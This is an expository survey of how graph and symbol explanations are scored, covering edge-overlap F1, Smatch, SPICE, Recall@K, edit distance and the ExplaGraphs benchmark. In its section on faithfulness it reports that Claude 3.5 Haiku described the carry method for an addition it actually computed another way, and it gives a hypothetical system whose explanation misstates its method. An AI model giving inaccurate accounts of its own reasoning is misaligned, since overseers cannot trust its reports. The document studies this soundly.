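# Evaluating Graph and Symbol Explanations in Reasoning Systems

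## What graph and symbol explanations are, and why they are hard to score

An automated reasoning system answers questions about material such as a text, a picture or a database. Many also give an explanation, which is a record of the facts and steps that should lead to the answer. The explanation is often ordinary prose, but some systems produce something more structured. A *graph explanation* shows facts, concepts or objects as points joined by lines. Each line stands for a relation or shows that one fact supports another. A *symbol explanation* is a chain of formal steps, such as a logical proof or a short computer program. Researchers have no agreed way to score either kind, even though both come in separate pieces, which ought to make them easier to check than a paragraph.

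Suppose someone asks whether a nail on a workbench will move when a magnet comes close. A graph explanation for "yes" might have three *nodes* (points), for the nail, the magnet and iron, and three *edges* (lines) joining them: the nail contains iron, the magnet attracts iron, and the magnet is near the nail. The edges have a direction, since "the nail contains iron" is not the same claim as "iron contains the nail".

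Nodes can also hold whole statements. *Graphionale* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) builds such graphs from the written reasoning of language models. The nodes are premises and conclusions, and the edges mark support or objection. A graph of statements is normally a *directed acyclic graph*, which means that following the edges never leads back to the starting point. A cycle would make a conclusion an indirect reason for itself. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) adds a reason specific to language models: they write in order, so each step can draw only on the question and on earlier steps.

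A symbol explanation of the same answer could be a *derivation*. It starts from *premises*, statements that the argument takes as given, and each step draws a conclusion from premises or from earlier conclusions by a rule of logic. In logical notation:

Iron(nail), ∀x (Iron(x) → Attracts(magnet, x)) ⊢ Attracts(magnet, nail)

In words, the nail contains iron, and a magnet attracts anything that contains iron, so the magnet attracts the nail. The step is *valid* because the conclusion must be true if both premises are true. The other common symbol explanation is a *program*, a list of operations that a computer runs to get the answer. Given a photograph of the workbench, a program might find the nails, keep those near the magnet, and count them. Graph and symbol explanations overlap because you can draw a derivation as a graph by making each statement a node, so difficulties with scoring one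 tend to affect the other.

### The position in 2023

Cross-modal reasoning combines different kinds of input, as when a system answers a written question about a photograph. In *A Survey on Interpretable Cross-modal Reasoning*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2023) sorted the explanations such systems give into visual, textual, graph, symbol and mixed ones, then examined how to evaluate them. They discussed graph and symbol explanations together and named an obstacle for each.

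Researchers could score visual and textual explanations with metrics from older tasks. If a system explains its answer by drawing a box around part of an image, they can compute *intersection over union*, which is the area shared by the drawn box and the correct box, divided by the total area the two boxes cover. For text, they could use BLEU, METEOR, CIDEr and ROUGE, which compare generated wording with reference sentences. For graphs, Xue and colleagues found no "universally accepted evaluation criteria for graph alignment", where alignment means matching the nodes or edges of one graph to those of another. Symbolic inference was hard to score for a different reason, which is that several inference paths may lead to the same result.

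The claim takes up only a few sentences, describes the field as of mid-2023, and is not supported by an experiment. Material for comparison already existed, since the same survey lists datasets whose annotations include graphs of the objects in a picture and programs for answering questions. Methods for comparing graphs existed too. *Reasoning in Computer Vision* (Sarkar et al., 2025) points out that specialists in pattern recognition had long studied graph similarity and *graph edit distance*, the lowest total cost of the insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one graph into another. The field lacked agreement on which comparison to use and what it would show.

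### Counting shared edges

The simplest comparison treats each graph as a set of edges and counts the overlap. Take the three edges about the nail as the *reference*, the explanation that a person wrote down as correct. Suppose a system produces four edges: the nail contains iron, the magnet attracts iron, the nail is grey, the bench contains wood. Two of them are in the reference. *Precision* is the share of the system's edges that are correct, here 2/4. *Recall* is the share of the reference edges that the system found, here 2/3. Either number alone is easy to inflate: a system that listed every conceivable edge would have perfect recall. The usual summary is therefore their harmonic mean, *F1*, which stays low if either of them is low:

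F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 4/7 ≈ 0.57

Sarkar et al. give a similar measure for visual reasoning, which divides the number of shared edges by the number of distinct edges across both graphs. For the nail example, this is 2/5, or 0.4. They call the measure coarse and note that it depends on exact matches between nodes and edges.

A second toy argument shows what such counting can miss. A system has four premises:

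1. Today is Sunday.
2. The library closes every Sunday.
3. Today is a public holiday.
4. The library closes on every public holiday.

The conclusion is that the library is closed today. Premises 1 and 2 are enough to prove it, and so are premises 3 and 4. An annotator who was asked for a reference explanation wrote down only the Sunday proof, so the reference graph has two edges, from premise 1 and premise 2 to the conclusion. The scores below are for five possible explanations when an edge counts only if the wording matches exactly.

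| Explanation | Does the conclusion follow? | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premises 1 and 2, same wording | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Premises 1 and 2, with 2 as "The library never opens on Sundays" | Yes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Premises 3 and 4 | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All four premises | Yes | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Premises 1 and 4 | No | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Premises 1 and 4 together don't prove the conclusion, because no premise establishes that Sunday is a public holiday. An explanation that cites them still scores the same as a correct explanation worded differently, and it scores higher than the proof that uses the holiday route, which is valid but gets zero.

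The reworded premise is an alignment problem. A matcher that accepts paraphrases would fix it and raise the score to 1. But premises 2 and 4 are also similar sentences, and a matcher loose enough to pair them would also give the broken argument full marks. The holiday route, by contrast, scores zero because its premises state different facts from the reference, so even a perfect matcher would not raise its score. Only a second reference or a check of the steps themselves can help.

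The made-up case is typical in having a second route. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) observe in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that most reasoning problems have many solution paths. *LogicGraph* (2026), a benchmark of problems with several proofs, describes writing out every valid path by hand as prohibitively error-prone.

### What an explanation can get right or wrong

One thing a reader may want to know about an explanation is its *step validity*, which is whether each step's conclusion follows from the premises it cites. Researchers define validity differently. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, found that some require a step to follow from the earlier ones, while others only require that it not contradict them. In mathematics, validity usually means that the calculation is correct.

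An explanation is *complete* if it contains everything needed to reach the conclusion. "Today is Sunday, so the library is closed" is incomplete, though few people would object to it in conversation. How much an explanation may leave out is partly a matter of taste, and annotators disagree about it. Lee and Hockenmaier cite the sentence "A part of something is present in that something", from a collection of explanations for science questions, which one team of annotators marked as necessary and another did not. A system that omits this sentence will lose recall when scored against the first team's references but not the second's.

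The fourth explanation in the table has the opposite fault, *superfluous parts*. Either pair of premises would be enough, and using all four adds nothing to the proof. The standard remedy is to ask for a *minimal support*, a set of premises that entails the conclusion and has no smaller subset that does. Liu and colleagues build this into their graphs by giving each step a minimal support drawn from earlier steps. Where several sets qualify, they use one of them, so a minimal explanation is not necessarily unique. They also separate steps with a route to the answer from "off-path" steps, and they warn against using length as a proxy, because a short chain can depend heavily on an off-path step, while a long one may contain a remark that has little influence on anything.

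Unlike these properties, *faithfulness* concerns the system that produced the explanation. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines an explanation as faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process, and as *plausible* to the extent that people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that nobody can judge faithfulness by reading the explanation, since a person who already understood the model would not need one. They object to human-written reference answers on similar grounds, because these record what people think the model should do. On this argument, a high F1 against an annotator's graph is evidence that the system's explanation resembles the annotator's, but it gives little information about how the system reached its answer. Sarkar et al. take the same view of structural scores in visual reasoning, where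 a high score may show only conformity to a proxy.

Lee and Hockenmaier report that "faithful" more often means consistent with the question and the earlier steps, which is closer to validity. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about a supplied text, uses the word in roughly that way, calling a step unfaithful if it departs from the text. Of the reasoning traces with at least one such step, 49.5% still reached the correct answer, in some cases because the model relied on memorized knowledge that happened to be right. This result is a good reason not to infer sound steps from correct answers, but it does not measure what happened inside the model.

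*Usefulness to a reader* is a separate property, which Wang and colleagues tested by giving 204 people reasoning puzzles with a language model's rationale, which was sometimes wrong. The rationale appeared either as a graph or as text with the same content. On verbal puzzles, the graph helped people follow wrong rationales less often, by about 14 percentage points, and correct them more often, by about 13. On visual puzzles, the graph reduced corrections by about 23 points. Yet people were less satisfied with the graph on verbal puzzles and more satisfied with it on visual ones, so their preferences can't replace a test of whether an explanation helps. A score computed from nodes and edges alone could not have predicted any of these differences, because the content was the same in both formats.

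### Valid but unfaithful, faithful but invalid

A system can give a valid but unfaithful explanation or a faithful but invalid one, even for the same answer. Suppose a system decides whether a number is divisible by 3 by checking only whether its last digit is. For 2,346, it correctly answers yes because the last digit is 6. If it explains that the digits add up to 15, which is divisible by 3, every step is valid, but the explanation is unfaithful because the system never added the digits. If it explains instead that 2,346 is divisible by 3 because its last digit is, the explanation is faithful but invalid, since 16 also ends in 6 and is not divisible by 3. A proof checker would accept the first explanation and reject the second, even though only the second reveals the flaw in the system's method.

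Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives a real example of a valid but unfaithful explanation. Researchers traced the internal computation of the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One path estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model described the standard school method of carrying the 1.

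The benchmark *RFEval* (2026) shows the reverse case. It gives models reasoning that supports a wrong answer, and a model that sticks to that reasoning is "faithfully wrong". After the analysis adjusted for differences between models and between tasks, the correlation between accuracy and faithfulness was 0.09, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Xue and colleagues were more hopeful about symbol explanations. They argued that when a model gets its answer by carrying out a deduction, the deduction is itself the explanation and so consistently reflects the model's process. This argument is fair for the order of operations, where a program that computes the answer has an advantage over an explanation the model writes afterwards. It is weaker for what happens inside each operation, since a program step named "find the nails" may run a neural network that responds to something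 other than nails. Jacovi and Goldberg advise treating "inherently interpretable" as a claim that still needs testing.

Nwadike and colleagues recommend one such test, which is to change a step that should matter and see whether the answer changes. If the divisibility system gives the same answer after someone alters the digit sum in its explanation, it probably didn't use the digit sum to reach that answer. These tests are still indirect. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, notes that they rest on different assumptions and can give different results, and it describes validating faithfulness as an open problem.

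### How far the wider field is from agreement

Graphs and proofs are a small part of research on explanations in AI, and the rest is not much more settled. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) searched the literature up to January 2025 for metrics that a computer can calculate without human judges. They found 362 publications that proposed such metrics, which they sorted into 41 groups. Half of the groups include five or fewer publications, and eight include only one. Few of the metrics come with a threshold for a good score, and they found no consensus on when to use each metric.

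By far the largest group, with 119 publications, compares explanations with a known correct answer, as edge-counting does. Dembinsky and colleagues also worry that human-written references tend to measure plausibility. They add that a truthful explanation of a model that reasons badly will score low on such a test, as the last-digit explanation above would.

The classification by Dembinsky and colleagues has no separate category for graphs of facts or for proofs. It includes rule sets only as simplified stand-ins for a more complicated model. For explanations in natural language, they found just two groups of metrics with documented use. Knowledge graphs store facts as entities joined by relations, and *RAW-Explainer* (2025) reports no consensus on how to evaluate explanations for them either, particularly when no correct subgraph is available for comparison. For now, Dembinsky and colleagues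 advise researchers to report several complementary metrics and to compare each score with that of a naive or random explanation.

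## Matching nodes in meaning graphs and scene graphs

Well before 2023, linguists were scoring graphs of sentences against reference graphs, and computer vision researchers were doing the same with graphs of images. Both groups had to match nodes between the two graphs, and they used different methods to do it.

*Abstract Meaning Representation* (AMR) represents the meaning of a sentence as a graph. Nodes stand for people, things and events, and labelled edges show how they relate. In the graph for "the boy wants to go", the wanting node has an edge labelled ARG0 to the boy, who does the wanting, and an edge labelled ARG1 to the going, which is what he wants. The going node has its own ARG0 edge to the boy, since he would do the going. Programs called *parsers* produce such graphs from text, and developers test a parser by comparing its graphs with ones that trained annotators drew.

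### Smatch, step by step

Cai and Knight (2013), in *Smatch*, proposed the metric that became standard for this comparison. *Survey of Abstract Meaning Representation* (2025) still lists Smatch and its variants as the most widely used. Its first step breaks each graph into *triples*, which are small statements that either name a node's concept or give one edge. Cai and Knight's example compares "the boy wants to go" with "the boy wants the football":

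| "The boy wants to go" | "The boy wants the football" |
|---|---|
| a is a wanting | x is a wanting |
| b is a boy | y is a boy |
| c is a going | z is a football |
| ARG0(a, b) | ARG0(x, y) |
| ARG1(a, c) | ARG1(x, z) |
| ARG0(c, b) | |

The letters are *variables*, arbitrary names that allow a graph to mention two different boys. Nothing in the graphs shows that x corresponds to a, so the second step searches for the best mapping. Each variable may have at most one partner in the other graph, and the best mapping is the one under which the most triples agree:

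F = max over mappings *m* of |*m*(G₁) ∩ G₂|

Three variables can be paired with three others in six ways. If x is paired with a, y with b and z with c, four triples match. The second graph has five triples and the first has six, so precision is 4/5, recall is 4/6 and F1 is 0.73. The next best mapping scores only 0.36, and Smatch reports the highest score. The best mapping pairs the football with the going. The two have nothing in common except that the boy wants them, but that is enough for the ARG1 edge to count as a match.

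Trying every mapping works only for very small graphs. If one graph has *n* variables and the other has *m*, where *m* ≤ *n*, there are n!/(n − m)! mappings. That is about 3.6 million for two graphs of ten variables and about 9 × 10³⁰ for two graphs of 29, the largest size in Cai and Knight's study. They proved that finding the best mapping is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large case.

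Smatch therefore uses *hill-climbing*. The program starts from some mapping and tries every small change, either moving one variable to an unused partner or swapping the partners of two variables. It keeps the best change, repeats, and stops when no change helps. It can stop at a *local optimum*, a mapping that no single change improves even though a very different mapping would score higher. The reported score is then too low, and the output doesn't show the error. Restarting from several random mappings reduces the risk. In Cai and Knight's test on 200 pairs of graphs, one random start gave the exact score 66.5% of the time, and ten starts gave it every time.

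*SMATCH++* (Opitz, 2023) repeated the comparison on a larger scale, with 1,371 pairs of graphs for each of six parsers. An exact solver raised the parsers' scores by only 0.1 to 0.3 points out of 100 and left their ranking unchanged. It took 98 seconds per parser instead of 50, so exact search is more practical for single sentences than its reputation suggests. But the errors grow with the graphs, and reached about a point when Opitz rewrote the same graphs in a longer form. Whole documents are harder still. *DocAMR* (2021) reports that the original program ran out of memory on 42 documents, even with 200 gigabytes. A version that pairs nodes only if they come from corresponding sentences finished in about four minutes.

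Opitz found a much larger distortion that arises before the search begins. AMR's guidelines let annotators write a location either as an edge or as a node with its own edges. When he converted the reference graphs from one form to the other and compared them with the originals, they scored 73.8 instead of 100. Converting both sides to the same form first restored the full score. Annotators and parsers mostly use the edge, so the effect on everyday comparisons is small, but a parser that favoured the node would lose many points for graphs that mean the same thing.

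### Small errors that change the meaning

Even with the best mapping, the score gives every triple the same weight. Yuen, Chan and Mishra (2026), in *Putting Meaning Back in Abstract Meaning Representation*, show a parser's graph for "The teacher asked the student to leave" in which the teacher leaves. A single edge points to the wrong person, so most of the graph still matches the reference. *An Incremental Parser for Abstract Meaning Representation* (2016) compares two parses of one sentence. One scores 56 and fails only on names, while the other scores 78 even though it labels almost every edge ARG0 and so shows very little about who did what. The paper proposes separate scores for subtasks such as names and roles.

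*Better Smatch = Better Parser?* (Opitz and Frank, 2022) examined how often this matters for good parsers. The study took two parsers whose Smatch scores were about as high as the agreement between human annotators. An experienced annotator judged 800 of their graphs against the original sentences and found between 58% and 69% acceptable, depending on the parser and the kind of text. One graph scored 0.88 but was unacceptable because it left out that a voice had woken the speaker. Two others scored only 0.2 but were acceptable because they differed from the reference only in using a more general sense of "look". The percentages are rough, since the sample consisted of sentences on which the two parsers differed and there was only one judge. Smatch did correctly rank a much weaker third parser below both. It seems reasonable for telling good parsers from weak ones, but poor for ranking good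 parsers against each other.

Yuen and colleagues recommend adding SemBLEU, a metric that counts matching paths of several edges as well as single edges. A wrong edge in the middle of a graph lowers the score more because it breaks every path through it. *AMR Similarity Metrics from Principles* (2020) explains that SemBLEU also avoids the mapping search by discarding the variables and comparing concepts directly. When Yuen and colleagues used a language model to repair a parser's graphs, SemBLEU rose by 5.2% and Smatch by 2.7%. They take this as evidence that SemBLEU is more sensitive to meaning.

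The results don't fully support that conclusion. The absolute gains were 0.035 and 0.022, and the score of a metric that counts the same edge many times will change more after any repair, whether or not the repair matters. Opitz and Frank had tested the point more directly on two collections. SemBLEU did not separate acceptable graphs from unacceptable ones significantly better than chance on either collection, while Smatch did on both, though weakly.

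### Scene graphs

A *scene graph* records the objects in an image, their attributes and the relations between them. *SPICE* (Anderson, Fernando and colleagues, 2016) uses scene graphs to score image captions. It turns the caption under test and several human captions into scene graphs, then lists each graph's contents as *tuples* of one, two or three elements. "A young girl standing on top of a tennis court" yields six tuples: (girl), (court), (girl, young), (girl, standing), (court, tennis) and (girl, on top of, court). The SPICE score is the F1 score over these tuples, with synonyms counting as matches.

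SPICE needs no search for a mapping because it merges all objects of one kind into a single node and stores their number as an attribute. Two women become one node, "woman", with the attribute "two". This is quick, but if one woman is sitting and the other standing, the graph no longer shows which is which.

SPICE is also stricter than Smatch about partial matches, and gives no credit for a tuple with one wrong element. Anderson and colleagues argue that relations such as "in" and "on" are so common that they deserve no credit when they join the wrong objects. Under that rule, "wanting the football" would get no credit for partly matching "wanting to go". They had also tried scoring captions with AMR graphs and Smatch, but found that this worked poorly. Across the entries in a 2015 captioning competition, SPICE scores had a 0.88 correlation with human judgments, compared with 0.53 for METEOR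 and 0.43 for CIDEr, which are both word-based metrics. This shows that SPICE can rank captioning systems, which is easier than judging a single caption.

The human captions go into one graph, so a candidate caption can get credit for facts that different people mentioned. Pooling is sensible for descriptions, since true statements about a picture remain true together, but it would be a mistake for arguments. If the reference for the library puzzle contained both the Sunday proof and the holiday proof, the broken explanation that cites premises 1 and 4 would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, the same as either complete proof.

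A different metric, *Recall@K*, is used for systems that produce scene graphs directly from images. The system ranks its proposed triples (subject, relation, object), and Recall@K is the share of the annotated triples that appear among its top K. Annotators rarely list every relation in a picture, so a precision score would penalize true triples that they left out. *RelateAnything* (2026) points out that common relations dominate the result because every triple counts equally. Researchers therefore often also report *mean Recall@K*, which *Open World Scene Graph Generation using Vision Language Models* (2025) describes as the same calculation done for each relation separately.

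Recall@K depends on conventions that readers may not notice. Some researchers let a pair of objects take up several of the K places, each with a different relation, while others allow each pair only one place. For the model in *RelateAnything*, this choice alone changed Recall@50 by 11.6 points on one dataset and by 19.0 on another.

### Edit distance, common subgraphs and assignment

Smatch and SPICE were made for particular kinds of graph, but there are also general methods. One is graph edit distance, the cost of the cheapest sequence of edits that turns graph G into graph H:

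d(G, H) = min over edit sequences (e₁, …, eₖ) of c(e₁) + … + c(eₖ)

The function *c* assigns a weight to each kind of edit, such as deleting a node or changing a label. Finding the sequence of edits with the lowest total weight is NP-hard in general, so the running time of exact methods can grow exponentially with the size of the graphs. *3D Scene Graphs* (2026), a survey of scene graphs for three-dimensional spaces, gives this running time as the reason researchers often use triple-based scores instead.

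The *maximum common subgraph* is the largest graph contained in both G and H. A common similarity score divides its number of nodes by that of the larger graph:

s(G, H) = |mcs(G, H)| / max(|G|, |H|)

In the strict version, any two nodes in the common part must have the same edge between them in both graphs, or no edge in either. This problem is also NP-hard.

*Optimal one-to-one assignment* is much cheaper. It starts with a table of similarities s(i, j) between each node *i* of one graph and each node *j* of the other, and looks for the pairing π with the highest total:

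max over one-to-one π of Σᵢ s(i, π(i))

The Hungarian algorithm solves this exactly in a time proportional to n³ for *n* nodes. The catch is that the similarity of two nodes can't depend on how the other nodes are paired, whereas an edge matches only if both its ends do. Opitz writes the full problem that Smatch has to solve as:

max Σ u(i, j) xᵢⱼ + Σ b(i, j, k, l) xᵢⱼ xₖₗ

Here xᵢⱼ is 1 if node *i* is paired with node *j* and 0 otherwise. The first sum counts matches that depend on one pair, such as shared concepts, and the second counts matching edges, which depend on two pairs. Multiplying two unknowns makes this a *quadratic assignment problem*, so the fast algorithm no longer applies. Even an exact solution may not settle which nodes belong together. Gorgi and Mirsohi (2026), in *Auditing Bayesian Graph Alignment*, stress that a high total doesn't show that any particular pairing is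 reliable, because very different mappings can score almost equally well.

### Two candidates that change places

Suppose the reference is a chain, A-B-C-D, with each edge labeled "causes". Candidate X omits D and the edge leading to it. Candidate Y has all four nodes and all three edges, but its edge from C to D has a different label. The node names are the same in all three graphs, so alignment is not an issue, and each edit counts as 1.

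| Measure | X | Y | Which is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 over edges | 0.80 | 0.67 | X |
| Graph edit distance (lower is better) | 2 | 1 | Y |
| F1 over nodes and edges together | 0.83 | 0.86 | Y |
| Maximum common subgraph, share of nodes | 0.75 | 0.75 | Neither |
| F1 over nodes, paired by name | 0.86 | 1.00 | Y |

X's two edges are both correct, so it has perfect precision and a recall of 2/3. Y gets two of its three edges right, so its precision and recall are both 2/3, and its edge F1 is lower than X's. Edit distance ranks Y higher because Y needs only one substitution, while X needs two insertions, a node and an edge. F1 also ranks Y higher if it counts nodes as well as edges, as Smatch does.

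None of these scores depends on what the wrong label is. Labeling the relation from C to D "leads to" would make Y as good as the reference, while "prevents" would give it the opposite meaning. A reader who relied on Y with "prevents" would be worse off than one who had X and knew nothing about D.

Edit distance at least lets a designer fix this by setting a higher penalty for some substitutions than for others. But deleting the wrong edge and inserting the right one has a total penalty of 2, so raising the substitution penalty can't push Y's distance above 2, which only ties it with X. To put X ahead, the designer would also have to lower the penalty for missing nodes or raise the penalties for inserting and deleting edges.

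### Pairing nodes by their words

Uniform Meaning Representation (UMR) extends AMR to a wider range of languages and records which words of the sentence each node came from. In *Word Alignment-Based Evaluation of Uniform Meaning Representations*, Zeman and Gamba (2026) use these records to pair nodes. They object that Smatch pairs as many nodes as it can, whether or not they are related. In their two hypothetical annotations of "You are the manager of the business", Smatch would pair the node for "you" in one graph with the node for the speaker in the other, because both have the concept "person". It would also pair the manager in one graph with an unrelated node that shares a grammatical attribute. These accidental matches can raise the score, and they don't help anyone find where two annotators disagreed.

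Their alternative, juːmætʃ (pronounced "u-match"), works as follows:

1. Pair nodes that come from the same word or words.
2. If a node has several possible partners, drop the least similar ones until one remains. An identical concept counts most, followed by identical attributes and values, then the presence of the same attributes whatever their values. Longer words also take priority over shorter ones, which are often function words such as "to".
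3. Pair nodes that have no words of their own only if their concepts are identical, and leave the rest unpaired.

juːmætʃ pairs most nodes using the words in the sentence, so it needs no NP-hard search. Zeman and Gamba tested it on 209 English sentences, comparing human annotations with graphs that a program converted from grammatical analyses. The F1 scores were 32.39 for Smatch, 25.05 for juːmætʃ and 18.46 for AnCast, an earlier metric for UMR. Smatch paired all 1,501 nodes in the converted graphs, while juːmætʃ paired 1,157. When Zeman and Gamba counted only the triples on those 1,157 nodes, the juːmætʃ score rose to about 33, so most of its gap with Smatch comes from the nodes it leaves unpaired.

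Zeman and Gamba acknowledge that a lower score doesn't make a metric more accurate. One of them checked the 203 unpaired nodes in one document and found that 166, or 82%, were correctly left unpaired. This supports their objection to forced pairing, but only one person did the check, and it doesn't show how many of the pairs juːmætʃ made are correct. The method also depends on the language. In the UMR data, 10% of nodes in Czech have no words attached, compared with 53% in Sanapaná, where speakers often leave subjects unexpressed. Graph explanations would be hard to match for the same reason if two systems drew their facts from different texts, because their nodes would have no common words to anchor them.

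### Aligning annotators before measuring agreement

*EmpiriGraph-Psy* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2026) takes nearly the opposite approach and ignores the nodes' names. Its dataset contains graphs of the findings in 210 psychology abstracts. The nodes are variables, such as a personality trait or a treatment outcome. An edge shows that two variables vary together, or that one affects another, is a component of another, or changes the strength of a relation. Annotators often give the same variable different names, so comparing names would make them seem to disagree more than they do.

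To measure agreement between annotators, Zhao and colleagues first run a quick search for the node pairing that makes the most edges match in direction and type. This resembles finding a maximum common subgraph, except that extra edges do not rule out a pairing. They then check whether both annotators gave each ordered pair of aligned nodes the same label, with "no edge" as one of five options. They score agreement with *Cohen's kappa*, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement expected by chance. On 50 abstracts, kappa for pairs of annotators was between about 0.56 and 0.60.

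These figures probably overstate the annotators' agreement somewhat. The alignment maximizes the number of matching edges before kappa measures edge agreement, and kappa's correction for chance doesn't account for this. Variables without a partner are also excluded, so a concept that only one annotator noticed doesn't count as a disagreement about edges.

The dataset's scores for language models rely on the same kind of alignment, and there Zhao and colleagues did check whether it pairs nodes that mean the same thing. In a sample of 100 pairs, 87 referred to the same variable. For instance, the alignment correctly matched "general working model of attachment" with "attachment variables" despite the different wording. The other 13 pairs show that unrelated variables can occupy similar positions in their graphs, and any credit for their edges is accidental.

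### One metric or several

These metrics use different criteria for treating two nodes as the same. Smatch uses the mapping that gives the highest score, juːmætʃ compares words, and EmpiriGraph-Psy compares positions in the graph. *OP3DSG* (2026), which builds scene graphs of rooms, requires two objects to overlap in space and have similar labels. Metrics for entailment trees, which are proofs written in ordinary sentences, align intermediate conclusions by the premises beneath them. A designer also has to choose what to count (nodes, edges or longer paths), how much to penalize each error, and whether to give credit for near matches. SPICE gives no credit for a tuple with one wrong element, whereas G-BERTScore, a metric for graphs of commonsense arguments, gives credit to edges with similar wording.

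The right choices depend on what the score is for. Someone looking for annotation errors needs node pairs that make sense, and should accept a lower score to get them. Someone ranking a dozen parsers can tolerate a few silly pairs if they affect all the parsers about equally. For an explanation of why a drug is safe, a reversed relation should lower the score far more than an omitted one. For a tool that gathers possibly relevant facts for an expert to check, an omitted relation should probably lower the score more.

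This is a good argument for task-specific metrics, but researchers can pick the one that suits their system. Yuen and colleagues' repair method makes its largest gains on the combination of dataset and metric that they recommend, though they also report Smatch scores and results on a standard dataset. A common metric lets readers compare systems from different groups and years, but only if everyone computes it the same way. This is why Opitz wants fixed rules for preparing graphs and an exact search where possible.

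Some researchers report both kinds of score. *A Differentiable 3D Scene Graph Metric via Contextual Hellinger Triplet Geometry* (2026) introduces a measure for graphs that a program will turn into three-dimensional scenes. Its main tests cover the generated scenes and people's opinions of them, but it also reports conventional recall so that others can compare results. The new method scored slightly below an older one on the strictest version of recall, which accepts only the top-ranked label.

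## ExplaGraphs and scoring at several levels

A benchmark can also combine comparison with a reference graph and checks that need no reference, as Saha, Yadav and colleagues did in *ExplaGraphs* (2021). A system receives a *belief*, such as "Factory farming should not be banned", and an *argument*, such as "Factory farming feeds millions". It has to predict the *stance*, which is whether the argument supports or counters the belief, and produce a graph that shows why. For this pair, the explanation includes four edges:

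- factory farming → causes → food
- millions → desires → food
- factory farming → has context → necessary
- necessary → not desires → banned

"Food" and "necessary" appear in neither text. They supply the common sense that links feeding people to a view about a ban. About 79% of the dataset's graphs contain at least one such added concept. The last edge means something necessary should not be banned, but its wording is odd because annotators had to choose from a fixed list of 28 relations, adapted from ConceptNet, a large database of everyday facts.

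### Rules for form and meaning

A graph is structurally correct if it is connected, has no cycles and has between 3 and 8 edges. It must also include at least two concepts from the belief and two from the argument, in their original wording. "Factory farming" counts toward both. No concept may be longer than three words. A program can check all of this, so the website where annotators drew the graphs enforced the rules as they worked.

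The semantic rules need judgment. Each edge has to make sense, and the graph as a whole has to be:

- *non-trivial*, so it can't just restate the belief, as an edge from "factory farming" to "banned" labeled "not desires" would;
- *complete*, so a reader needs no further knowledge to get from the argument to the belief;
- *unambiguous*, so it points to the correct stance and no other.

The claims don't have to be true. Annotators accepted subjective claims for the sake of argument, so a weak argument can have a correct graph.

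To test these properties, Saha and colleagues showed three people the belief and the graph, without the argument, and asked whether the graph supported the belief, countered it or was incorrect. A graph passed if the majority answer matched the known stance. At first 67% passed. Two rounds of repairs by other annotators raised this to 90%, so about one reference graph in ten still failed. The dataset has 3,166 belief-argument pairs. The 400 in the test set have two reference graphs each, because a correct explanation can take several forms.

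### What each level computes

*Stance accuracy* is the share of items with the right stance. Only those items go on to the next level, *structural correctness*, where a program checks whether the graph follows the rules of form. A graph that fails either level gets the worst possible value on every later measure. The last level has four scores.

Saha and colleagues measured *semantic correctness* with a classifier, which they made by training the language model RoBERTa on beliefs and graphs that people had verified. They added artificial errors by randomly inserting, removing or replacing edges. The classifier takes the belief and the list of edges and predicts "support", "counter" or "incorrect". The graph passes if the prediction matches the true stance. Like the human verifiers, the classifier never receives the argument. A graph with a different reason for the same stance could therefore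 pass, as long as it included two concepts from the argument.

*G-BERTScore* treats each edge as a short sentence. It uses BERTScore, a measure of how similar two texts are according to a language model, to compare every edge in the system's graph with every edge in the reference. It then finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity, S:

precision = S / edges in the system's graph

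recall = S / edges in the reference graph

The reported score is the F1 of precision and recall. If a three-edge graph is matched to a four-edge reference with edge similarities of 1, 0.9 and 0.8, their sum S is 2.7, so precision is 0.9, recall is 0.68 and F1 is 0.77. If there are two references, the better match is used. Matching whole edges avoids the hard search that Smatch needs, but it allows "food" to match "meals" in one edge and something else in the next. The score probably also drops too little when a "not" is missing, since the rest of the sentence is the same.

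*Graph edit distance* scores each edit as 1 and divides the total by its largest possible value, giving a number from 0 (identical) to 1. So replacing "food" with "meals" counts as much as replacing "desires" with "not desires".

*Edge importance* uses another RoBERTa model, which estimates the probability of the correct stance from the belief, the argument and the graph. A program deletes one edge at a time, and an edge is important if the probability falls. The metric doesn't test faithfulness, because the probability comes from a different model than the one that produced the graph. It can also undervalue a graph with two good routes to the same conclusion, since deleting an edge from one route leaves the other intact.

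Only G-BERTScore and edit distance need a reference graph; the other metrics need at most the correct stance. The table gives the results for human-written graphs and for the best system of 2021. That system predicts nodes and edges jointly, under constraints that keep the graph connected and free of cycles.

| Score | Reference graph needed? | Human-written graphs | Best 2021 system |
|---|---|---|---|
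| Stance accuracy | No | 91.0 | 72.5 |
| Structural correctness | No | 91.0 | 62.5 |
| Semantic correctness, by classifier | No | 83.5 | 20.0 |
| Semantic correctness, by people | No | 80.3 | 12.5 |
| G-BERTScore | Yes | 71.1 | 50.0 |
| Edit distance (lower is better) | Yes | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| Edge importance | No | 46.8 | 26.2 |

A graph that fails one level also fails the levels after it, so the later scores partly measure whether a system follows the format. People judged only 62.5% of the best system's graphs and accepted 20% of those, for an overall score of 12.5%. They judged only 38.7% of the graphs from a system based on the language model T5 but accepted 27% of those, for an overall score of 10.5%. The best system produced more graphs in the right form, but a smaller share of them made sense.

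### Scoring human graphs as predictions

The column for human-written graphs comes from a test in which Saha and colleagues scored reference graphs as if a system had produced them. They call the results an upper bound. Neither the paper nor its appendix specifies how they paired the two references for each test item. If they had compared each graph with itself, every item with the right stance would have had a distance of 0. The reported average is 0.38, so they almost certainly compared two different graphs for the same item.

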